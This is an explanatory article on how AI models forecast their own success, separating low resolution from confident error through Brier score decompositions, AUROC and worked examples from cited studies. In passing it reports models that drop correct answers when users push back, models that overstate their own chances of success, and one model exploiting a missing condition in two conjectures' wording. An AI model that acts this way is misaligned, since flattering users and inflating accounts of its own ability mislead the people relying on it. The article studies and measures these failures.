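# Low resolution and confident error in AI models' forecasts of themselves

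## What a self-forecast is and the two ways it can fail

A self-forecast is a probability or rate that an AI model gives for its own success or behaviour. Someone about to give a coding agent a software bug can first ask how likely the agent is to fix it. A company testing a chatbot can ask it how often it would drop a correct answer when a user objects. People want these numbers to help them decide which tasks to delegate, which answers to check, and when to bring in a stronger model or a human.

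Self-forecasts can fail in two ways. Low resolution means that the model gives nearly the same forecasts to the cases where it succeeds and the cases where it fails, so the forecasts don't help in choosing between cases. Confident error means that the model gives some cases probabilities of success far above its actual success rate on them. A model can have either failure or both.

Most research concerns success on a task, where the outcome is yes or no. Forecasts of behaviour are usually rates. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran nine behavioural tests on models from six labs and asked the models to predict their own results. The sycophancy test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, separately for each exam subject. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject. Because the forecast was the same throughout, it could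 not show in which subjects the model gave in more often, and it was also too low. Underestimating a rate of harmful behaviour is the same failure as overestimating the chance of success on a task, because in both cases the model predicts a better result than it gets.

### Three invented models and five measures

Suppose three models each attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 60. Model A forecasts a 60% chance of success on every task. Model B forecasts 98% on 50 tasks and succeeds at 42 of them, then forecasts 85% on the other 50 and succeeds at 18. Model C forecasts 99% on every task. Five basic measures describe how they differ.

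- The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the forecast event happened. For all three models it is 60%.
- *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 80% to ten tasks and eight succeed, those forecasts are well calibrated.
- The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, with success coded 1 and failure 0. A forecast of 90% costs 0.01 if the task succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, so lower is better.
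- *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average absolute gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, taken over groups of similar confidence and weighted by their size. A model that forecasts 90% on everything and succeeds at 70% has an ECE of 0.20.
- *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random success received a higher forecast than a random failure, ties counting half. If every success got 70% and every failure 69%, AUROC would be a perfect 1. Guessing gives 0.5.

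| Model | Mean forecast | Success rate | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 91.5% | 60% | 0.312 | 0.315 | 0.75 |
| C | 99% | 60% | 0.392 | 0.390 | 0.50 |

Model B's 98% group succeeds 84% of the time, a gap of 14 points, and its 85% group succeeds 36% of the time, a gap of 49. The average gap is 31.5 points. For AUROC, pairing each of the 60 successes with each of the 40 failures gives 2,400 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 1,344 of them, and the two forecasts tie in 912. Adding half the ties gives 1,800 out of 2,400, or 0.75.

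A has low resolution, B makes confident errors but ranks tasks usefully, and C has low resolution and makes confident errors. A scores better than B on both the Brier score and ECE. But A's forecasts don't help someone who can hand over only 50 of the tasks choose which ones, while B's higher forecasts identify a group of tasks with an 84% success rate.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) makes the same complaint about ECE, using a similar pair of hypothetical models. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a forecaster ranks answers perfectly but is terribly calibrated because it gives 100% to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one.

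Real models come close to all three. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) describes one similar to Model A. The raw probabilities of Jais, an Arabic–English language model, were overconfident. Rescaling them with a single fitted number brought its confidence close to the base rate on almost every question. Calibration error became small, but AUROC stayed between 0.58 and 0.60.

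One example of Model B comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis and forecast its chance of settling each one. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its mean forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). It solved about 5% of the problems it forecast at 50–59% and three of the eight (37.5%) it forecast at 80–89%. The AUROC was 0.714, but this is a rough estimate because nine successes are few and some of them shared a proof strategy. The overconfidence is far too large to be chance, though the design excluded low forecasts because the model kept only problems to which it gave at least a 50% chance.

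A deployed language model that runs on users' own devices resembles Model C. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of that model, found a mean stated confidence of 98.8 out of 100 on factual questions and an AUROC of 0.471, slightly worse than guessing. When nearly every forecast is 99%, ECE is roughly 99% minus the accuracy, so the audit treats AUROC as more informative.

### When and how researchers get the number

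A model can make a self-forecast before, during or after a task. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) collected forecasts before and after. Before solving, the model received only the question, with an instruction not to solve it, and estimated its chance of getting it right. After solving, it received the question with its own answer and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) collected forecasts during the task by asking coding agents for a new probability after every tool call (each use of an outside program).

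Asking for a forecast in advance is tricky with models that reason before they reply, because they can solve a short task in hidden reasoning and then report the result as a forecast. Barkan and colleagues prevented this on single-step tasks by setting the reasoning budget to zero.

A model has more information when it forecasts later, but its forecasts improve only sometimes. In Kale's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.50 before solving to 0.79 afterwards on mathematics, but fell from 0.77 to 0.70 on logic puzzles. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 hard software tasks. All three ranked the tasks slightly better before any code existed than after reading the finished patch. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.64 before and 0.55 after. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so the results show only that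 seeing the finished work did not clearly help.

Strictly speaking, a self-forecast is what the model states. Researchers can ask for one from any model with a text interface, even if a company keeps the model's internals closed. They also obtain a model's confidence in three other ways, and the same measures apply to all four.

Token probabilities are one measure of a model's confidence. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each a probability. Cacioli averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over each answer and used the result as the model's confidence in that answer. On trivia questions, four small open models reached AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.85. The average partly measures how fluent an answer is, not just whether the model has the fact.

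Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) group the answers by meaning before counting, so that "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" count as one. The confidence in an answer is the share of samples in its group, or that share weighted by token probabilities.

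Agreement among a model's repeated answers can be misleading because the model can repeat its mistakes. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, drew three extra answers to each of 99 trivia questions. A DeepSeek model made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra answers matched the wrong one. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.77 for that model, compared with 0.96 for the confidence it stated with its answer. These figures are imprecise because there were so few errors, but the four unanimous mistakes show that agreement does not guarantee a correct answer.

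The last source is the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. Researchers train a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), the best probes beat stated confidence in all three subject areas tested.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) also reports a gap between stated and internal confidence. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that handles images and text, stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in each of 19 image conditions. In most conditions, its stated confidence detected errors at or near chance, while an internal measure reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.99. A model whose stated forecasts are flat may still carry information about its own errors.

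### Two meanings of "confidently wrong"

"Confidently wrong" can mean that a model's forecasts of its own success are too high overall, or that it gives some tasks it will fail the same forecasts as tasks it will complete. The difference matters because a record of past outcomes is enough to correct the first problem.

Recalibration replaces stated probabilities with corrected ones, using a rule fitted to past outcomes. For Model B, the rule replaces 98% with 84% and 85% with 36%. This removes B's gaps of 14 and 49 points and leaves the order of its tasks unchanged.

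But eight of Model B's failures are among the 50 tasks it forecast at 98%. The correction lowers all 50 forecasts to 84%, which doesn't separate the eight failures from the 42 successes. No rule that takes only the forecast as input can separate them, because it must give all 50 tasks the same output. This is low resolution among high forecasts, and B has some of it even though its ranking is useful overall. Model C has no useful ranking, so correcting its forecasts from 99% to 60% only makes them the same as Model A's.

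Kaddour and colleagues ran a comparison on real agents that helps to distinguish the two meanings. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished patches by an agent built on the same model, it gave them a 73% chance of success on average, against a true rate of 35%. The researchers then told the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving a number. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that failed, so they were lower overall but no better at separating good patches from bad.

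Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its forecasts by 8 points on working patches and 16 on failing ones, and Gemini 3 Pro lowered its forecasts by 5 and 18. Larger drops on failing patches would be expected if the bug hunt found real information about the failures, which recalibrating the old forecasts could not have provided. With only 100 tasks, the difference between working and failing patches was not statistically significant for either model.

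### Where the distinction comes from

Psychologists first developed these ideas to describe people. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) distinguish metacognitive bias from metacognitive sensitivity. Bias is a person's overall level of confidence, whether they are right or wrong. Sensitivity is how well their confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Confident error is upward bias, and low resolution is a lack of sensitivity. In their example, which resembles Model B, a woman gets 60% of her answers right but rates each correct answer 90% likely to be right and each error 80%. Fleming and Lau also link bias and sensitivity to work on probability judgement, in which researchers split the Brier score into matching parts.

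Fleming and Lau warn that a single overall rating cannot separate bias from sensitivity. A person who rates her memory nine out of ten and then does badly may be reluctant to admit a weakness, or may be unable to notice her lapses. Distinguishing these explanations requires a rating for each trial. Similarly, a single predicted success rate for a whole batch of tasks can reveal a model's overconfidence but not its resolution. Fleming and Lau also describe the human version of a model giving a task it will fail the same forecast as one it will pass. Someone who vividly hallucinates a target will reasonably report high confidence in having seen it.

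The early landmark for language models is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They studied P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct after proposing it, and P(IK), for "I know", the probability that it will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers. The researchers estimated P(IK) by adding a separate output to the network and training it on the results of 30 sampled answers per question. They considered having the model write a percentage instead, but early experiments showed no major gains, so their P(IK) results do not come from stated forecasts.

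Larger models were generally better calibrated, and P(IK) worked well on the kind of question it was trained on. New kinds of task were harder, and on them one failure could occur without the other. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's P(IK) ranked arithmetic problems very well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its Brier score was a mediocre 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training improved the Brier score to 0.042 but raised AUROC only to 0.99. On a story-completion task, the ranking was poor at first, with an AUROC of 0.61.

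Later researchers extended the idea from short questions to behaviour and long tasks. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, which worked on simple tasks but failed to beat baselines when the situation called for a longer response. Kaddour and colleagues adapted P(IK) to mean "the probability that I succeed" at a whole software task. The hope that scale would solve the problem has weakened since 2022. Barkan and colleagues tested models on 1,140 programming tasks and found all of them overconfident. Most were better than chance at ranking tasks by their chance of success, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this than the rest, with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception.

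## Splitting the Brier score into reliability and resolution

Model B has a worse Brier score than Model A (0.312 against 0.240), although B's forecasts help someone choose between tasks and A's don't. The Brier score combines two things in one number: how closely stated probabilities match success rates, and how much success rates differ between tasks that get different forecasts. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated them in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) with this identity:

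Brier = REL − RES + UNC

REL, the reliability term, measures how far stated probabilities differ from observed frequencies, so a high REL is bad despite the name. RES is resolution, and a higher value is better because it lowers the score. UNC, the uncertainty term, depends only on the base rate, so the forecasts don't affect it.

Confident error produces a high REL, and low resolution means an RES near zero. Underconfidence also raises REL, because the formula squares the gaps. Telling overconfidence from underconfidence therefore requires looking at the forecasts.

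### Deriving the identity

The derivation starts by grouping cases that have the same forecast. Each group has a forecast f, a success rate s and a share w of all cases. The base rate across all cases is b. In Model B's 98% group, f is 0.98, s is 0.84 and w is 0.5, while b is 0.6.

Each success in a group adds (1 − f)² to the score and each failure adds f². A share s of the group are successes, so the group's mean score is

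s(1 − f)² + (1 − s)f² = f² − 2fs + s

Adding and subtracting s² turns the right-hand side into

(f − s)² + s(1 − s)

The first part is the squared gap between the forecast and the success rate. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which would remain even if the forecast matched the success rate. For Model B's 98% group, the two parts are 0.020 and 0.134. For its 85% group, they are 0.240 and 0.230.

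The Brier score is the average of these group scores, weighted by group size. Writing Σ for a sum over groups,

Brier = Σ w(f − s)² + Σ w·s(1 − s)

The first sum is REL. The second needs one more step. Because the group success rates average out to the base rate, Σ ws = b, and two facts follow:

Σ w·s(1 − s) = b − Σ ws²

Σ w(s − b)² = Σ ws² − b²

Adding these two lines cancels Σ ws² and leaves b − b², which is b(1 − b). So the second sum in the Brier score equals b(1 − b) − Σ w(s − b)². Here b(1 − b) is UNC and Σ w(s − b)² is RES, which completes the identity.

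The identity is exact when every case in a group has the same forecast. Researchers often have to group similar forecasts into bands instead, which makes the identity slightly inexact.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* makes the terms more intuitive by comparing three sets of forecasts for the same cases: the issued forecasts, the same forecasts recalibrated to their groups' success rates, and the base rate repeated for every case. REL is how much recalibrating the issued forecasts improves their score. RES is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the base rate, and UNC is the base rate's score.

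For Model B, the issued forecasts score 0.312, the recalibrated ones 0.182 and the base rate 0.240. Poor calibration therefore adds 0.130 to B's score, and the information in its forecasts lowers the score by 0.058 relative to the base rate. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution.

One term can improve while the other barely changes. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that images of white blood cells showed cancer. Some practised with probabilities from an accurate but cautious AI model, and mainly learned to give less extreme probabilities themselves. When they later worked without the AI, their REL had fallen by about a third, from 0.063 to 0.041. Their RES had risen by 0.010, not clearly more than in groups that had seen other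 versions of the AI's output.

### The skill score and the three invented models

Comparing raw Brier scores can mislead when base rates differ. In *External Correspondence*, Yates (1982) imagines two diagnosticians. One scores 0.13 on patients of whom 10% have a disease, and the other scores 0.23 on patients of whom 45% have it. Lower scores are better, but the first diagnostician did worse than forecasting 10% for every patient, which would have scored 0.09. The second did better than forecasting 45% for every patient, which would have scored about 0.248.

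The Brier skill score builds in this comparison. It is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of a reference forecast. If the reference is the base rate, its Brier score is UNC, and substituting Murphy's identity gives

Skill = 1 − (REL − RES + UNC) / UNC = (RES − REL) / UNC

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, and one who always repeats the base rate has a score of 0. The score is positive only if resolution exceeds the reliability term, which is the condition *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) sets for calling a forecast useful.

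For Model B, REL is 0.5 × 0.14² + 0.5 × 0.49², or 0.130. Its groups succeed 84% and 36% of the time, each 24 points from the base rate, so RES is 0.24², or 0.058. Models A and C each have a single group whose success rate is the base rate, so their RES is zero. C's forecasts are 39 points too high, so its REL is 0.39², or 0.152.

| Model | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score | Skill | Skill after correction | AUROC |
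|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.130 | 0.058 | 0.240 | 0.312 | −0.30 | +0.24 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.152 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.392 | −0.63 | 0 | 0.50 |

Correcting the numbers sets REL to zero, so the remaining skill is RES / UNC. B goes from worse than the base rate to clearly better than it. C's skill rises only to zero because its forecasts contained no information.

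A skill score alone cannot show which of these situations a model is in. Suppose another model forecasts 87% on all 100 tasks and also succeeds at 60. Its REL is 0.27², or 0.073, and its RES is zero, so its skill is −0.30, the same as B's. Correction would raise B's skill to +0.24 but this model's only to zero.

Reporting the two parts separately solves this problem. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) describes the usual method, which expresses both terms as fractions of UNC. B's resolution is then 0.24 and its reliability is 0.54. For the model that always forecasts 87%, the corresponding values are 0 and 0.30.

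Skill scores also have a problem when the base rate is close to 0 or 1, because UNC is then very small. A model that succeeds at 99% of its tasks and always forecasts 90% has an excellent Brier score of 0.018 but a skill score of −0.82. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, concludes that scores cannot be compared fairly across sets of events with different frequencies.

MacKay also warns about using skill scores as rewards. The Brier score is *proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A skill score can lose this property if its base rate comes from the cases being scored.

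The base rate can also be too easy to beat. Siegert recommends comparing a forecaster with whatever one would otherwise use. In his example, forecasts of European summer temperatures are compared first with the historical distribution of temperatures, then with a prediction based on the previous summer's temperature. Changing the reference nearly halved the measured resolution, from 0.079 to 0.043 on a related score for continuous quantities. For an AI model, a stronger reference might be its past success rate on each type of task. A model could beat its overall base rate just by giving higher probabilities of success on algebra than on geometry, but a user could get the same information from a record of its past results.

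### A real case: forecasts on open conjectures

Khaitan and colleagues' study of ChatGPT's forecasts on open conjectures gives enough detail to calculate every term. The model drew up its list of 100 conjectures, half obscure and half moderately well known, on August 12, 2026. It then worked on them until September 1, using literature searches, computation and parallel copies that reviewed one another's work. Each solution that counted has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

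The audit removed 13 conjectures, leaving 87. Eight of the 13 had been solved before the model gave its forecasts, two by the model itself and six in published work it had missed. The wording of two more omitted a condition, and the model exploited the omission. The other three did not pose a clear true-or-false question.

The researchers published a Brier score of 0.351 but not Murphy's terms. The last two columns below come from applying the formulas above to their table of forecast bands.

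| Forecast band | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved | Success rate | Adds to REL | Adds to RES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% | 0.1100 | 0.0015 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% | 0.0706 | 0.0006 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% | 0.0586 | 0.0010 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% | 0.0186 | 0.0068 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% | 0.0093 | 0.0001 |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 9 | 10.3% | 0.267 | 0.010 |

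In the top row, for example, the mean forecast is 47.7 points above the success rate. Squaring 0.477 gives 0.228, and multiplying by 42/87 gives 0.110 for reliability. The success rate is 5.6 points below the base rate, and the same steps give 0.0015 for resolution.

UNC is 0.103 × 0.897, or 0.093. The three terms combine to 0.350, slightly below the published Brier score because forecasts within a band vary. The skill score is about −2.8, so the model's Brier score is nearly four times what it would have been with a forecast of 10.3% on every problem.

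Confident error accounts for almost all of this shortfall. Replacing each forecast with its band's success rate would raise skill from −2.8 to about 0.11. That is still low, so the model's forecasts also have low resolution. Even 0.11 is probably optimistic, because the correction is scored on the same 87 outcomes used to make it.

The remaining information could still be useful. The model solved four of the 17 problems (23.5%) to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and five of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician who used the forecasts only to pick out those 17 would have seen a success rate more than twice the overall 10.3%. But the forecasts were far too high to take literally, since they implied about 54 solutions and the model produced nine.

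Some of the high forecasts rested on real mathematical structure that the model later used. In other cases, the model treated a plausible first step as most of a proof. For example, it gave 85% to a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It reduced the problem to two conditions on the signs of certain quantities but could not prove them, so the conjecture stayed open.

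The resolution estimate is fragile because about two-thirds of it comes from the eight problems in the 80–89% band. If the model had solved two of them instead of three, RES would have been 0.005, half as large. Khaitan and colleagues tested the model's ranking by resampling groups of related problems from a slightly larger set of 92, and got a 95% interval for AUROC of 0.41 to 0.91. The interval includes 0.5, so the ranking may be no better than guessing.

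The model chose the problems in this study and kept none that it rated below 50%, so the list probably favours problems whose difficulty it underestimated. Its average error might be smaller on conjectures that someone else chose. We also cannot tell from the results whether the model recognises problems that are hopeless for it.

The researchers also did not show that the model spent equal effort on every problem. If it worked harder on the ones it rated highly, its forecasts could have been partly self-fulfilling, which would make the resolution look better than it was.

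In the conjecture study, the reliability term makes up about three-quarters of the Brier score. Yates cites work by the meteorologist Frederick Sanders, who found that miscalibration was usually a small part of weather forecasters' Brier scores and that removing it would not have improved their skill much. Their four-day forecasts were worse than their one-day forecasts mainly because resolution was lower.

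Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, applied Murphy's decomposition to 12 language models on 38 tasks. After answering, each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other qualities, such as how much effort the task took and how pleasant it was. Averaged across models, confidence had reasonable resolution but high calibration error. Effort, with the scale reversed, had the highest resolution and the lowest calibration error.

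Pleasantness ratings had lower calibration error than some of the others, but only because they stayed close to the mean. Model A does the same thing to a greater degree, which is why a low REL is not impressive on its own. The calibration results also depend on the method used to convert ratings into probabilities, since a model that rates its effort at 3 out of 10 has not stated a chance of success.

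### How resolution differs from AUROC

Resolution and AUROC both measure whether forecasts distinguish successes from failures, and neither depends on the exact probabilities. If Model B had forecast 2% and 1% instead of 98% and 85%, both would be unchanged. But the two measures can give conflicting results, for two main reasons.

Unlike resolution, AUROC depends on whether events given higher probabilities happen more often. Yates describes a market analyst whose stocks always rise when he gives them a 20% chance of rising and never rise when he gives them 70%. His resolution is perfect, because his forecasts completely separate the stocks that rise from those that don't, but his AUROC is 0. An investor who knew his record could profit by doing the opposite of what he suggested, while one who took his forecasts at face value would lose money. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati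 and Johari, 2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster who states 0% for every event that happens and 100% for every event that doesn't, and so has both the highest possible RES and the highest possible REL, which is 1.

RES also differs from AUROC in that it depends on the base rate. Model B gives its higher forecast to 70% of its successes and 20% of its failures, and those two percentages alone determine its AUROC of 0.75. Suppose they stayed the same, but B faced harder tasks and succeeded at only 10% of them. The group given the higher forecast would then have a 28% success rate, and the group given the lower forecast would have a 4% success rate. AUROC would still be 0.75, but RES would fall from 0.058 to 0.011, and the best skill that correction could achieve would fall from 0.24 to 0.12.

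These figures are close to those for ChatGPT's conjectures, where the AUROC was 0.714, the base rate 10.3% and the best achievable skill 0.11. The low resolution in that study therefore reflects the model's low success rate as well as how well it ranked the problems. When successes are rare, most of the highly rated cases fail even if the ranking is fairly good. AUROC is the better measure for comparing a model's ranking ability across easy and hard sets of tasks, while resolution is better for estimating how much corrected probabilities would improve on the base rate.

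Neither measure shows which forecaster is more useful for a particular decision. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* gives an example with two perfectly calibrated forecasters and a base rate of 50%. The cautious one predicts 50% on two-thirds of cases, 0% on a sixth and 100% on a sixth. The steady one predicts about 21% on half the cases and 79% on the rest. Both have a resolution of 1/12, and their AUROCs are 0.78 and 0.79.

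Suppose someone acts only when the probability exceeds a threshold, and gains the amount by which it does. At a threshold of 25%, the cautious forecaster gives a larger average gain (0.292 against 0.269 per case). At 50%, the steady forecaster gives a larger one (0.144 against 0.083), because most of the cautious forecaster's cases have a probability of exactly 50%, where acting gains nothing.

### Other ways to split the score

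Sanders published a simpler decomposition in 1963, a decade before Murphy's. It appears halfway through the derivation above, where the Brier score equals REL plus the average variance of outcomes within groups. Yates calls the second part "Sanders resolution", which is confusing because lower values are better. This part equals UNC − RES, which is also the Brier score the forecasts would get after correction. It is 0.182 for Model B and 0.083 for ChatGPT's conjectures.

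Yates's own alternative avoids groups altogether:

Brier = UNC + variance of forecasts + (mean forecast − base rate)² − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes

The squared difference between the average forecast and the overall success rate measures overall bias. For Model B it is 0.315², or 0.099, which is most of its REL of 0.130. Subtracting 31.5 points from every forecast would remove this bias, but the forecasts would be 66.5% and 53.5% for groups that succeed 84% and 36% of the time. These forecasts are too close together, which accounts for the rest of B's REL. For ChatGPT's conjectures, overall bias accounts for 0.264 of a REL of 0.267, so nearly all of the confident error was a general overestimate of about 51 points.

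Unlike Murphy's resolution, the covariance shows whether successes tend to get higher or lower forecasts than failures. It is positive when they get higher ones, and its size depends on the gap between the two mean forecasts. ChatGPT's mean forecast was 70% on the conjectures it solved and 61% on those it didn't.

Yates's version is less suited to separating the two failures because it depends on the stated numbers. Model B's covariance is only 0.016 because its forecasts of 98% and 85% are close together. Correcting them to 84% and 36% raises the covariance to 0.058, although the correction adds no information about which tasks will succeed. Murphy's RES is 0.058 before and after the correction.

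In Yates's formula, varying the forecasts less reduces their variance, which lowers the score, but it can also reduce their covariance with outcomes, which raises the score. Constant forecasts reduce both to zero. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, rewrites the formula as three penalties that cannot be negative: one for forecasts that vary more or less than outcomes do, one for imperfect correlation with outcomes, and one for overall bias. Model A's whole score of 0.24 comes from the first penalty, because its forecasts never vary.

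A more recent approach divides differences in Brier score into bias, information and noise, which is variation in forecasts unrelated to the outcome. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used it to compare versions of a language model trained with different scoring rules as the reward. The version trained on the Brier score improved most through better information, while the version trained on an asymmetric rule had the largest gain from reduced bias. The versions' calibration curves and forecast distributions differed even where their Brier scores improved by similar amounts. The method relies on a statistical model of how the forecasts arise, and the improvements it implied differed from the observed ones by one or two percent of the original Brier score.

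## Measuring the two failures without being misled

Anyone who applies Murphy's identity to real forecasts has to decide how to group them, how many cases to collect, which tasks to combine and what to compare the result with. Each decision can make the forecasts look more or less informative than they are.

### Grouping forecasts into bands

When evaluators sort forecasts into bands such as 80–89%, Murphy's three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that two more terms make up the difference:

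Brier = REL − RES + UNC + WBV − WBC

WBV is the variance of forecasts within bands. WBC is twice the covariance of forecasts and outcomes within bands, so it is positive when successes tend to get higher forecasts than failures in the same band.

A wide band can hide a model's resolution. If an evaluator puts Model B's forecasts of 98% and 85% in a single band from 80% to 100%, that band has a mean forecast of 91.5% and a success rate of 60%. REL is then 0.099 and RES is zero, so B seems to have no resolution. The three terms add up to 0.339, but B's Brier score is 0.312. Adding WBV (0.004) and subtracting WBC (0.031) corrects the total to 0.312.

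In forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures, Stephenson and colleagues found that the three terms combined exceeded the Brier score by up to 25% when they used few bands. They recommend a "generalized resolution", RES − WBV + WBC, which depended much less on band width. This only partly corrects Model B's resolution, giving 0.027 in the single band, less than half the true value of 0.058. The covariance is small because B's two forecasts are close together, which is common among overconfident models. If a model uses only a few distinct probabilities, it is safer to group forecasts by exact value. Otherwise, evaluators can check whether their conclusions hold when they change the band width.

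### Resolution that comes from chance

Narrow bands have the opposite problem. Suppose a model gives a different probability to each of 87 tasks. Every group contains one task, so its success rate is either 0% or 100%. RES then equals UNC, its highest possible value, even if the model picked its probabilities at random.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree in larger groups. If forecasts carry no information, the success rate in a group of n cases still varies around the base rate b by chance, with a variance of b(1 − b)/n. The group's weight is n/N, where N is the total number of cases, so each group adds about b(1 − b)/N to resolution. With K groups, the expected total is about

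(K − 1) × UNC / N

The formula has K − 1 instead of K because the base rate comes from the same cases.

For the 87 conjectures in Khaitan and colleagues' study, sorted into five bands, this gives 4 × 0.093 / 87, or about 0.004. The measured resolution was 0.010, so uninformative forecasts would have scored over 40% as high on average. The chance level also depends on the base rate, and would have been 0.011 if the model had solved 60% of the problems.

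Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, proposed a correction. It starts with a quantity c, which sums over all groups with at least two cases:

c = (1/N) × Σ n·s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

Here s is the group's success rate. The corrected terms are

- REL − c
- RES − c + UNC/(N − 1)
- UNC + UNC/(N − 1)

They combine to the same total as before. For the conjectures, c is 0.006 and UNC/(N − 1) is 0.001. Resolution falls from 0.010 to 0.005, and the best skill recalibration could achieve falls from 0.11 to about 0.05. The reliability term falls only from 0.267 to 0.261. Chance can therefore explain much of the model's apparent resolution but almost none of its confident error.

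The correction reduces bias but not noise. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* reports a simulation with 250 forecasts, six possible forecast values and a true resolution of 0.029. Over 100 runs, the uncorrected estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average, and the corrected one was too low by 0.0003. But both estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across runs, so a single evaluation could easily be wrong by a quarter of the true value. Corrected terms can be negative, which usually means there is no clear sign of resolution or miscalibration in the data.

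ECE has a similar problem. It averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) recalculated ECE on random subsets of a 771-item test of gender bias and found that it varied much more across subsets of 50 items than across subsets of 500. The larger subsets vary less partly because they share most of their items.

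Evaluators can use an open-source R function from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) instead of writing this code themselves. It returns the standard terms, the two within-band terms and the bias-corrected terms.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Suppose a model forecasts 90% on every task in an easy benchmark and 50% on every task in a hard one of the same size. It succeeds at 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. Within either benchmark, the model's resolution is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. If an evaluator combines the two benchmarks, resolution becomes 0.09 and AUROC becomes 0.81, both higher than Model B's. The forecasts show which benchmark is harder, but they don't help anyone choose between tasks in the same benchmark.

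Weather researchers encountered this problem first. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, warned that common scores can overstate forecasters' skill when they combine forecasts from places and dates where an event's frequency differs. A forecaster could get a better score just by knowing which places are rainy.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software engineering. An agent attempted two tasks from the Django project ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each attempt by its task's observed failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but only 0.50 within either task, because all ten attempts at a task get the same score.

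Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled result as a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In the Django example it is 18%. In large datasets it is usually tiny, so the pooled figure says almost nothing about differences between attempts at one problem. Bulut reconstructed a published method that predicts success from a model's internal activations after only four tokens. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but within problems it was 0.496, which is no better than guessing. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found a smaller drop for a measure of certainty based on token scores. It ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 80% of the time when the two came from different questions and 58% of the time when they came from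 the same question.

How to test a forecast depends on what it is for. Someone deciding which tasks to give an agent wants to know which are hard, so comparing different tasks is the right test. Someone deciding whether to stop an agent halfway through a task needs a forecast that distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at that task.

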